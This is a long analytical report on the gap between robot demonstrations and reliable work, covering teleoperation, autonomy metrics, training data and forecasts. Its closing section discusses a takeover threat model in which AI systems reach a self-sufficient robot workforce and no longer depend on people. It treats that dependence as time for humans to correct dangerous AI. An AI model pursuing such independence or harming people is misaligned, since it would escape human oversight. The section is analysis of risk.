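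Some of the evidence has become stronger since February. A robot from the company Sunday has folded hundreds of varied garments in homes it had not encountered before, and Figure's humanoids have sorted parcels for more than 200 hours. But Figure ran that test at its own headquarters, so it does not show that a customer can use the robots in a working warehouse.

Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is controlled or forgiving. A controlled environment is one that people can arrange around the robot, such as Vulcan's work area. In a forgiving environment, small errors rarely cause failure. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course and still arrive, but it can't grasp a glass if its hand is off by the same distance.

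The commercial cases fit this pattern fairly well. BMW's job had a tolerance of only 5 millimetres, but the parts, racks and fixture were all known in advance. Small mistakes in folding towels do little harm, and a laundry can also keep its folding station the same every day. A household kitchen is much less predictable, because people keep moving things, and much less tolerant of mistakes, because many of the objects can break or spill.

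## Remote operators and robots sold to households

A customer who collects a bag of folded laundry can't tell whether a robot's policy did all the folding or a remote operator did some of it. A company can accurately describe a robot as deployed even when people do part of its work remotely, so to judge the robot, a buyer needs to know how often and for how long they step in. The same applies to the robots that several companies sell, or have promised to sell, for homes.

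### Forms of remote help

In full teleoperation, a person controls the robot throughout the task. 1X offers this as Expert Mode for its humanoid, NEO. The owner chooses a chore and a time in an app, and an employee connects at that time and controls the robot to do it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). This saves the owner time but doesn't save labour overall.

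In other systems, the policy works alone until it gets stuck, and a person then takes over briefly. Weave Robotics, a San Francisco startup, does this with its laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0. When the robot has trouble with a garment or makes a mistake it can't fix, a specialist watches through cameras on the robot's head and wrists, corrects the problem in 5 to 10 seconds and hands control back, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*.

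A person can also help by approving an action that the robot's software proposes, such as picking up one of two objects, or by choosing another action. This takes little time and works over a slow connection because the software still controls the robot's movements. But it helps only when the difficulty is in deciding what to do, not in carrying out the movement.

Developers can train models on recordings of this help, as Physical Intelligence does with experts' corrections in its RECAP method. Weave updates its models every week, according to *Weave's partial autonomy strategy*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra.

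### What 92% autonomy means

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its π0.6 model at customers' sites. Weave's robots folded laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots packed online orders in warehouses. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports, citing Sergey Levine, that Weave's robot ran autonomously 92% of the time and Ultra's packed 165 items an hour.

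Weave counted autonomy as a share of total running time:

*a* = 1 − *H* / *T*

The share of time that a robot works autonomously is 1 − *H*/*T*, where *H* is the time a person controlled the robot and *T* is the total time. This share differs from the share of garments that the robot folded alone. Suppose every garment takes 90 seconds to fold, and a person controls the robot for 7 of those seconds. The robot is then autonomous about 92% of the time, but it folds no garment without help.

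The percentage also doesn't give the number of interventions. If each one lasts *d* on average, the mean time between interventions (MTBI) is:

MTBI = *d* / (1 − *a*)

If a robot works autonomously 92% of the time and each correction lasts 5 to 10 seconds, an operator would have to intervene every one to two minutes. If each intervention lasted two minutes, the operator would have to intervene only every 25 minutes. Both robots would need the same operator time, but the first would be much harder to leave unattended.

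Weave reported that when Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in pretraining, interventions per full load of laundry fell by 50%, and the number of times the robot missed two or more grasps in a row fell by 42%. This is good evidence that data from a working robot can reduce the help it needs, though Weave didn't say how many loads it compared.

Ultra filmed a robot packing orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes. Ultra chose which shift to publish, so it may be better than average, but a full shift is still far more informative than a short clip. A remote team steps in when the model fails, so the robot's rate of 165 items an hour presumably includes items that people helped pack. A warehouse that pays for packed orders may not mind, but the rate doesn't show how many items the robot would pack alone.

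Loki Robotics' cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts, with remote operators handling unusual situations. The company did not publish the share of time under human control or the number of interventions, so it is unclear how much labour the robots saved. Rivière and Denain estimate that one of the robots took about ten times as long as a person to take out a bag of rubbish.

### How many robots one operator can serve

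If each robot needs help 8% of the time, one operator can serve at most 12 robots, because 12 × 8% is 96% of the operator's time. In practice the number is lower, because robots sometimes need help at the same moment. If *n* robots each need help a share *q* of the time, independently of one another, the chance that two or more need it at once is:

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *nq*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

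For ten robots at 92% autonomy, this is about 19%.

| Autonomous share of time | Most robots per operator | Chance that at least two of ten robots need help at once |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 62% |
| 92% | 12 | 19% |
| 96.4% | 27 | 5% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.4% |

Waiting time accumulates because a robot that needs help stays stuck while others join the queue. If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, with the same 8:92 ratio of help to autonomous work, each robot would spend about 10% of its time waiting when one operator serves ten robots, and about 14% when one operator serves 12.

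Robots wait much less when operators work as a shared team. If ten operators together serve 100 robots, each robot waits only about 1% of the time, even though there are still ten robots per operator. This is a strong reason for a company to run one remote centre for all its customers instead of placing an operator at each site.

These calculations assume that robots get stuck independently, which they often won't. A faulty software update or a network failure could stop a whole fleet at once. Household robots would also get many of their requests at the same times of day, such as after dinner. A company would need enough operators for the busiest hour, and some of them would have little to do the rest of the day.

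### NEO's first year on sale

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. The robot weighs 30 kilograms and runs for about four hours on a charge. It is supposed to open doors, fetch objects and switch on lights by itself from the start, and to learn harder chores with help from remote experts.

Early independent reviews of NEO mostly tested its remote operators. Компьютерра recounts that the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern spent a day with the robot. A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from a fridge. When the New York Times podcast Hard Fork tried NEO, the robot failed to pick up an object from the floor and had trouble keeping its balance, and a person again had to finish the tasks.

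These sessions are weak evidence about what NEO's policy can do today, because the policy did so little of the work. They are better evidence about the hardware, which can evidently do several kitchen chores when a person controls it. But if a trained operator can't get the robot to do a chore, a better policy may not be enough to fix the problem.

There is little record of deliveries so far. In July 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO would reach its first American homes at the end of the year and that operators would control it at first. That month, 1X also showed new hands that can sense touch and control how hard they grip. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) noted that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called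 NEO "upcoming", although 1X's chief executive had promised that robots would reach homes within the year. By then, some 1X employees were using defective NEO heads, without bodies, to control their televisions.

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators will do a large part of NEO's work at first, so the first deliveries won't show that the robot can work alone, even if 1X meets its deadline. Early buyers must agree to let employees see their homes through the robot's cameras. 1X says operators connect only at the agreed time and with the owner's permission, it can blur people in the video, and owners can declare rooms off limits. A light ring on the robot's head shows when someone is connected.

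Scheduled sessions protect privacy better than brief takeovers in one respect, because the owner knows when someone will be watching. Operators can't schedule a 5-second correction that a robot may need at any moment. The owner would have to give blanket permission in advance or approve each request, which would defeat much of the robot's purpose.

### Isaac, Memo and Optimus

Weave originally promised a mobile robot called Isaac that would tidy the home and fold laundry while its owner was out. It was due to ship in autumn 2025, according to the company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, and owners could ask Weave to operate it remotely for tasks it couldn't yet do.

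Weave launched a much less ambitious robot, Isaac 0, in February 2026. It stands in one place and folds laundry that someone has put on a table, taking 30 to 90 minutes per load, according to New Atlas.

Isaac 1, announced in July 2026, is closer to the original promise. It moves on wheels, picks up dirty clothes, folds and puts away clean ones, makes the bed and tidies shoes and toys. It costs $7,999 or $449 a month. It doesn't load or run the washing machine, and a human operator can take over for tricky tasks, according to Popa's *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (2026). IT之家's *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026) reports that the robot can fold simple clothes such as shirts and shorts by itself, but a person has to control its arms remotely to fold trousers and other difficult items. Weave planned to ship it in autumn 2026, so even on schedule the mobile robot would arrive about a year late.

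Sunday's Memo has the strongest test results of the home robots, but a shorter commercial record. It folded 778 of 785 garments in unseen homes. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain described it as still in alpha, an early test version. Sacra's *Weave's laundry-first expansion* places Memo among simpler wheeled robots costing less than $10,000.

Folding at a bed is also only part of the job Memo would have in a home. Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday, told WFTV in May 2026 that many robot models can't remember enough for chores that continue across several rooms. A robot clearing a table has to keep track of where the dishwasher is when it's out of the camera's view. To address this, Sunday gave its model a 3D map of the home and trained it with scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data. Canberk said this helped in new homes but gave no success rate.

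Tesla's Optimus is further from households than Musk's 2024 remark about babysitting suggested. In October 2026, Tesla announced it had built the first production-quality robots on a line in Fremont, California, that is designed to make a million a year. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. Musk said Tesla still had to improve the robot's AI and hands, and make it durable enough not to wear out after a month.

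易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla didn't disclose how many robots it had built, how many orders it had or any revenue from them. The production line's capacity therefore can't be used to estimate deliveries. Musk said the line would take at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week.

| Robot | Price | Promise | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
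| NEO | $20,000 or $499 a month | First homes in 2026 | Still "upcoming" on 3 November 2026 |
| Isaac | $7,999 or about $450 a month | Mobile home robot in autumn 2025 | Stationary version launched in February 2026; mobile version due in autumn 2026 |
| Memo | Under $10,000 (Sacra's figure) | Laundry first, then other chores | Alpha in February 2026; company test in unseen homes in July |
| Optimus | Not set | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | First production-quality robots in October 2026 |

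Of these four robots, only Weave's has a reported record of regular work for customers, and that record comes mainly from laundries. Independent reviewers have not measured success rates for any of the four over weeks in an ordinary home. Doing so would require a household that the company doesn't pay and a log of every human intervention.

### A crutch or a route to autonomy

Critics can argue that remote help hides unreliability and only defers its costs. Sacra's *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics* warns that labour may simply move behind the app instead of disappearing. If interventions stay frequent, each $7,999 robot sold adds to the company's wage bill, and the company becomes mainly a service business.

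The cost of remote help depends heavily on how often the robot needs it. For a rough estimate, suppose a home robot works 60 hours a month and remote operators cost $20 an hour. At 92% autonomy, it needs 4.8 hours of help, which costs $96, or about a fifth of Isaac 1's monthly fee. At 60% autonomy, the help costs $480, more than the whole fee. NEO's $499 would pay for about 25 hours of full teleoperation, leaving nothing to cover the robot itself. A company could subsidise that much help for a few hundred early customers, but not for a mass market.

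The argument for using remote operators is that robots can do useful work and gather data long before they can work alone. Sacra also makes this argument. Robotaxi companies similarly use remote staff to help cars that already carry passengers. With a household robot, the customer gets folded laundry from the first day, and the developer learns which garments the robot has trouble with. A laboratory would struggle to collect the same variety of clothes.

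Some evidence suggests that robots need less human help as they get more training data and practice. Interventions fell by half when Weave's data went into pretraining, and *ALOE* reports that the share of time under human control fell from 81% to 6% over several rounds of practice. But each result came from a single narrow job, either packing or folding. A robot that does many household chores would collect fewer corrections for each one, so its need for help could fall much more slowly.

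Such data can also come from outside customers' homes. Because Tesla has no large fleet of working robots, it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, reports that the robots will start from human data and then practise in simulation and the real world. This would keep unfinished robots, and strangers watching through their cameras, out of people's homes. But it would cost far more, and a practice site may lack the odd objects and layouts that make homes difficult.

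Both readings can be right about different companies. Remote help looks like a sound investment if interventions per load or per order keep falling while the work stays equally hard. If a company reduces interventions by accepting only easy garments, or doesn't publish the figures, buyers have little reason to expect that it will stop needing operators. Weave and Ultra have offered some encouraging evidence, while 1X has not yet shown how much of NEO's work in customers' homes will need an operator.

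Developers may also start selling home robots before they eliminate remote help. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Physical Intelligence's team said in April 2025 that robots would be ready for homes at about 98% to 99% reliability, with a teleoperator finishing the tasks that fail. The team particularly liked the idea of robots that tidy and fold laundry overnight, when a failure wouldn't interrupt anyone. Someone would still have to be awake to help the robot, or it would have to leave unfinished work until morning.

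## Why the gap persists and how fast it may close

Roboticists disagree about why robots still need so much human help. Some blame a shortage of data, others the lack of a sense of touch, fragile hardware or the cost of testing. The cause affects forecasts because a company can buy more data within a year or two, but developing a better robot hand could take much longer.

### The 100,000-year data gap

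Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data behind a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of amounted to about one year. Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, took the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and didn't show the steps, but ordinary assumptions give a similar result. Suppose developers train a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), each token is three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

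15 trillion × 0.75 / (240 × 525,600 minutes a year) ≈ 89,000 years

One robot recording nonstop for a year would produce 8,760 hours of data, close to the 10,000 hours used to train π0. Goldberg wrote that collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's at that rate would take 100,000 years.

Developers now collect data much faster, if recordings of people count.

| Source | Years of continuous recording |
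|---|---|
| π0's robot data (2024) | 1.1 |
| LingBot-VLA's robot data (2026) | 2.3 |
| Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines, over four years | 22 |
| GEN-1's recordings of people (2026) | at least 57 |
| Figure's Index, recordings of people (2026) | about 2,100 added per year |
| All of YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | 35,000 |

At Index's current rate, Figure would need about 48 years to collect 100,000 years of experience. If that rate doubled every year, Figure would need less than six years.

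Goldberg doubts that video of people can replace robot data, because it contains no motor commands and software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images. In Figure's trial in 30 homes, the best test of this so far, pretraining on the human recordings in Index raised the success rate from 8% to 56%, so such recordings can evidently teach a robot a great deal. But people made them for Figure, and ordinary YouTube videos may be much less useful.

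Robots may also need far less than 100,000 years of data. GEN-1 reached 99% on several repetitive tasks with roughly 50 years of data. The variety of the data matters too. π0.5 improved when its developers drew the same number of training samples from more homes. *Capability vs. Deployability* (Tinelli and Paxton, 2026) describes existing robot data as islands, with many possible movements and situations missing between them. More hours of the same movements and situations would add little.

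Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and collecting data as they work. Ambi, which he cofounded, has sorted more than 100 million parcels this way. Over 22 robot-years, that is about 520 parcels an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel "a few times an hour", and three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%. So even with 22 years of data on one job, the robots still need occasional help. It is also hard to collect varied data this way, since customers won't use a general-purpose robot until it is useful.

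*Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Letian Fu, 2026) describes a way to make synthetic demonstrations from scans of the objects and one video of a person doing the task. Software then renders many variations with a robot in the scene. One graphics card produced demonstrations 27 times as fast as a human teleoperator. However, the method doesn't simulate the forces between objects, so the demonstrations don't teach a robot how hard to grip.

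### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the vacuum-robot maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data, however much they have. He points out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded by learning from huge datasets, but only after engineers had put the raw signals into a suitable form. For speech, they split the sound into short frames and frequency bands, building on decades of work on telephones. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

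The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

This experiment is less convincing than it looks. As one reader of the essay pointed out, the woman had relied on touch all her life and lost it suddenly, whereas a robot could learn from the start to use other signals. She also eventually lit the match. Brooks gave a better example in reply to another reader. People can reach into a bag, recognise objects they can't see and pull out the right one. A robot that relies on ordinary cameras can't do that, however it is trained.

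Later results partly contradict Brooks. His essay cited Holson's Robot Olympics as a list of things robots couldn't do, and three months later Physical Intelligence's robots did many of them without a sense of touch. They succeeded only about half the time, and the developers trained them by teleoperation rather than on video of people, but touch was less necessary for these tasks than Holson had expected. The shirt task failed because of the gripper's width, which touch sensing wouldn't have fixed.

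Sunday's 99.1% success rate in folding clothes is weaker evidence against Brooks. He quotes Holson's explanation that folding suits today's robots because a simple pinch is enough, the camera can see the grasp, and an error of a centimetre or more does little harm. Figure's chores mostly share these features.

Some robot makers seem to think touch will help, including 1X, whose new hands for NEO can sense it. Fu describes how it could be used with industrial parts. When a gripper picks up a part, its fingers hide some of it from the camera. A touch sensor can measure the part's angle in the grip so that the robot can straighten it before inserting it. A fair test of Brooks's argument would compare the same robot trained on the same tasks with and without such sensors, including tasks where the hand blocks the view.

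### Hands, batteries and falls

Brooks also writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Commercial experience gives this some support. Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot at BMW, and Elon Musk has said that Tesla must keep Optimus from wearing out after a month.

Simpler robots last much longer. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that one Sawyer, an industrial robot from Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours when its factory shut it down. That is about 17 years of single shifts, or 28 times the total running time in Figure's BMW pilot. Sawyer had no legs and typically used a simple gripper or suction cup, so its record doesn't show how long a humanoid hand will last.

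Repairs can easily exceed the downtime a customer will tolerate. Tinelli and Paxton suggest that a laundry robot working eight hours a day, six days a week, should be available 99.5% of the time. That allows about 14 minutes of downtime a week, so a fault that takes an hour to fix could occur only about once a month, even if nothing else went wrong.

Batteries look like a smaller problem. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids run for minutes rather than hours, but he gave no measurements. 1X says NEO runs for about four hours. If recharging takes two hours, a robot with that battery life could work 16 hours a day. A company with several robots can also swap them when one needs to recharge, as Figure did during its parcel livestream.

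The danger of falling is harder to avoid. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass increases eightfold, and so does the energy of its moving limbs at a given speed. It also falls twice as far, so the energy of the fall is 16 times as great. An ordinary emergency stop may increase the danger, because a balancing robot can fall when its motors lose power.

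Makers can reduce the danger with lighter robots, such as the 30-kilogram NEO, but these can't lift as much or support an elderly person. In a comment on the 2025 essay, someone apparently speaking for Agility called 24 months a conservative estimate for when a factory robot could safely leave its separate work area, which would be around autumn 2027.

None of this explains why a robot misses a toy or folds a towel badly. Many of the robots with reliability problems, including those that ran π0.5, have wheels or stay in one place. Better hardware would make robots safer and cheaper to keep running, but most of the failures in Figure's and Physical Intelligence's tests would probably remain.

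### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine takes about ten times as many trials to verify, as the 3/*n* rule implies. Each is also harder to reach, because developers learn much of what they need from failures, which become rarer as reliability improves. The table assumes three minutes per attempt.

| Current success rate | Attempts needed to see 100 failures | Robot time |
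|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 99% | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 5,000 hours |

A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would log 5,000 hours in two and a half days, while a laboratory with two robots would need about four months. This gives a large advantage to companies that already have robots at work.

Retraining requires more testing, because the new policy may fail where the old one succeeded. A company that updates its models every week, as Weave does, would need 150 hours of failure-free trials per task each week to keep showing 99.9% reliability. Rerunning past failures takes much less time, but it won't reveal new ones.

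The need for extensive testing can't explain a success rate of 56%, though. Figure didn't need thousands of trials to find out that its robot often failed to clear a living room. Testing becomes a major obstacle only once a robot is quite reliable, perhaps at around 99%. The results of pretraining and practice suggest that better data matters most below that level.

### What robotaxis suggest

Self-driving cars are a precedent for robots because they worked well in demonstrations years before they could operate without human supervision. Several of the dates below come from *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), in which Brooks draws them from his own experience.

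| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Brooks attends a talk showing a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich |
| 2007 | The DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest, makes the idea seem practical |
| 2012 | Brooks rides in a Google car on a California highway |
| 2020 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opens a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix |
| 2026 | Waymo has permission to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco |

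The first public service came 13 years after the 2007 contest, but applying that interval to robot foundation models requires an arbitrary choice of starting point. Counting from RT-2 in 2023 would put the first comparable household service in 2036, and counting from π0.5's trials in unseen homes would put it in 2038. Counting from 1961, when a computer-controlled arm at MIT was already stacking blocks, would have given an uninformative forecast of 1974.

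Sergey Levine gave several reasons to expect robots to progress faster than self-driving cars did in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. When Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, developers had no vision systems that worked reliably in new places and no language models to supply common sense, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies. Mistakes in housework are also usually less serious than a car collision, which can't be undone. A robot that folds a shirt badly can refold it and learn from the error.

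The comparison with self-driving cars also understates some of the difficulties of household robotics. A car does one task, mainly by controlling its steering, power and brakes while avoiding contact, whereas a household robot has to do many tasks and touch things. Brooks counts about 80 joints in a humanoid with five-fingered hands, and Levine himself called manipulation a much harder problem in some ways. Robots that do laundry will probably arrive sooner than the robotaxi schedule suggests, but a robot that can run a household may take longer.

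Robotaxis also show that a service can start long before it stops needing human help. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer agents, remote staff who advise the cars, and gig workers who do things like shut a door a passenger left open.

Such help can fail when many machines need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. Some cars sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked traffic.

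### How past forecasts have fared

Several forecasts about robots and self-driving cars are now old enough to judge, at least provisionally.

| Forecast | Made | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car and technology executives: 20 dated forecasts about self-driving cars | 2017 | 18 due by the end of 2025, none met by Brooks's count |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | 2018 | Nearly wrong by the end of 2024 |
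| Brooks: no laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 | 2018 | Right |
| Brooks: no laboratory robot that can carry a parcel from van to hallway before 2025 | 2018 | Right |
| Holson: current methods won't do the Robot Olympics tasks | 2025 | Largely wrong within four months |
| Levine: something useful in one or two years (a hope) | September 2025 | Arguably met, with remote help |
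| 1X: NEO in its first homes in 2026 | October 2025 | Not met by 3 November |

Brooks's record is good, but his method makes it easier to be right. A forecast that something won't happen before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2029 or never. He also scores his own forecasts, sometimes using a strict definition of the event he predicted. He wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032, but he didn't count it as a clear miss because people help the cars remotely.

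Levine hoped for a robot that did something people wanted, competently enough to do it "for real". Weave's laundry robots, which use Physical Intelligence's model, came close within months, though people still controlled them 8% of the time.

In this small set of forecasts, the optimists' errors mostly concerned machines that would work everywhere without help, while the sceptics' errors concerned narrower achievements, such as one robot turning one kind of key or a taxi service with remote staff. This is a reason to check exactly what a forecast covers before deciding whom to believe.

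The most important forecasts are still unresolved. Levine's median estimate was that robots would be able to run a household by themselves in five years, by 2030. In the same month, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, he had predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

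These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Levine was talking about robots of any shape, and Brooks expects plenty of useful robots with wheels and simple grippers. But a robot that runs a whole house would need better hands than Brooks expects by 2036, so he and Levine can't both be right about 2030. Brooks's claim about profit may be tested sooner, because GXO's chief executive expects a return on its humanoids in a couple of years. Even then, people could disagree about whether lifting totes requires minimal dexterity.

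Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away", as Scientific American reports. According to The Robot Report, Huang and Elon Musk both expect humanoids to replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. These forecasts are so vague that it will be hard to judge whether they were right.

Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Buyers installed perhaps 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. If annual installations tripled every year, the worldwide total for all uses would be about 7 million by the end of 2030, so the forecast will almost certainly fail even if the robots work well.

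### Comparing robots with software

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates a widely used measure of progress in software called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, since 2023.

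The trend is more certain than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Robotics has no agreed series like this. Companies test different robots on different tasks and seldom repeat an old test with a new model. The time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for a robot. A robot can fold napkins for 24 hours but may fail to put a key in a lock, which takes a person two seconds. Driving doesn't provide such a series either, because robotaxi companies don't publicise how often their cars need remote help. Brooks says people believe the cars need it every few miles.

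A rough conversion is still possible. If a robot fails at a constant rate *λ* per minute of human-equivalent work, it completes a task of length *t* with probability *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. Its time horizon is then:

*t*<sub>50</sub> = ln 2 / *λ*

Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the horizon. The assumed human times in the table are 5 seconds to put away a toy and 15 seconds to fold a piece of cloth.

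| Test | Success rate per item | Items at 50% success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, toys in unseen homes | 94% (implied) | 11 | about 1 minute |
| Figure, towels in unseen homes | 89% (implied) | 6 | 1.5 minutes |
| Sunday, clothes in unseen homes | 99.1% | 77 | 19 minutes |
| Dyna, napkins at one workstation | 99.4% | 115 | 29 minutes |

The horizons differ by a factor of about 30, mostly because some jobs are much narrower than others, but all of them are far below 27 hours.

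The speed of improvement is even harder to estimate. OK-Robot failed on 41.5% of single objects in January 2024, and Figure's robot failed on about 6% of toys in September 2026. If the two tests were equally hard, the failure rate halved about once a year. Progress can look much faster within a single company. Generalist's average failure rate fell from 36% with GEN-0 to 1% with its next model, GEN-1, which is more than five halvings, but the company chose the tasks and trained for them.

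Suppose a household wants a robot with a 99% chance of getting through an hour of mixed chores without a failure. That requires a time horizon of about 69 hours, which is 12 doublings from Figure's one minute. Robots would reach it in 2038 at one doubling a year, or in spring 2030 at the software pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. These dates are close to Brooks's and Levine's forecasts, so much of their disagreement can be understood as one about the rate of improvement. The calculation is very rough and ignores speed, safety and any chores that Figure's robot can't yet do at all.

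Robots will probably improve more slowly than software. A computer can attempt thousands of programming problems at once and check the answers automatically. Robots have to practise in real time, and someone often has to reset the scene and judge the result. Software models also do worse where checking is difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful.

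Robots could still improve very fast for a time, because their data is growing so quickly. Index alone adds about as much experience every four hours as Goldberg's one-year dataset contains. Figure's pretraining curve suggests that more data will keep helping, although it measures how well the model predicts movement, not whether robots finish chores.

Even a clear trend on robot benchmarks might overstate progress in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those on the companies' own work. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a gap that large would mean a delay of about a year and a half. If they doubled once a year, the delay would be more than five years.

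## What the gap implies for AI's physical agency

The implications of the gap between demonstrations and reliable work depend on how much independence a job requires. A laundry can make good use of a robot that needs help twice a shift, but a household would soon tire of it. Robots that had to keep an AI system running with no people around would eventually break down permanently.

### Four levels of independence

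To have a 90% chance of finishing *N* chores in a row without help, a robot must have a failure that needs a person on at most about 0.105/*N* of its chores. The table applies this 90% standard to a plausible span for each of the first three levels.

| Level | Span without help | Most failures needing a person |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged-site work: one task in a place that people have set up for the robot | An eight-hour shift | One in 76 hours |
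| Familiar-site work: many tasks in a place the robot knows | A day (20 chores) | One in 190 chores |
| Unfamiliar-site work: ordinary tasks in a new place | A week (140 chores) | One in 1,300 chores |
| Self-sufficiency: building, supplying and repairing the machines that AI runs on | Indefinite | None that robots can't repair or work around |

The spans are judgment calls, and failures that could injure someone would have to be much rarer. Figure's parcel-sorting fleet came close to the target for arranged-site work, though it relied on swapping robots. Its MTBI was probably at least 67 hours if it needed no help. Helix 2.5 failed 44% of its trials in unseen homes, nearly 600 times the failure rate in the table.

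Self-sufficiency needs a different kind of standard, because failures that nobody can fix accumulate. If each robot in a fleet broke down once a month and the other robots could repair 99% of the faults, half the fleet would be gone in just under six years without replacements. The robots would therefore also have to build new robots, along with the necessary parts, factories and power supply.

### The case that the gap buys time

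In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, about a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. The AI systems would have enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves if every person suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct the buildings that house the chips.

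The milestone matters for AI risk because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. This leads to a hopeful argument. Robots can't do most of this work today, and better software alone won't change that quickly. Any AI system will therefore depend on people for some years, however good it is at programming or science, and people can use that time to find and correct dangerous behaviour.

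Cotra agrees about the dependence but doubts that it will last. She thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where the two compared forecasts, he put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

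Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the software, which is improving quickly. Lee puts more weight on hands, durability and repair costs. He also expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. The remaining work is spread across many places, because somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile or in a particular crawl space when the machine can't do the task.

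Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

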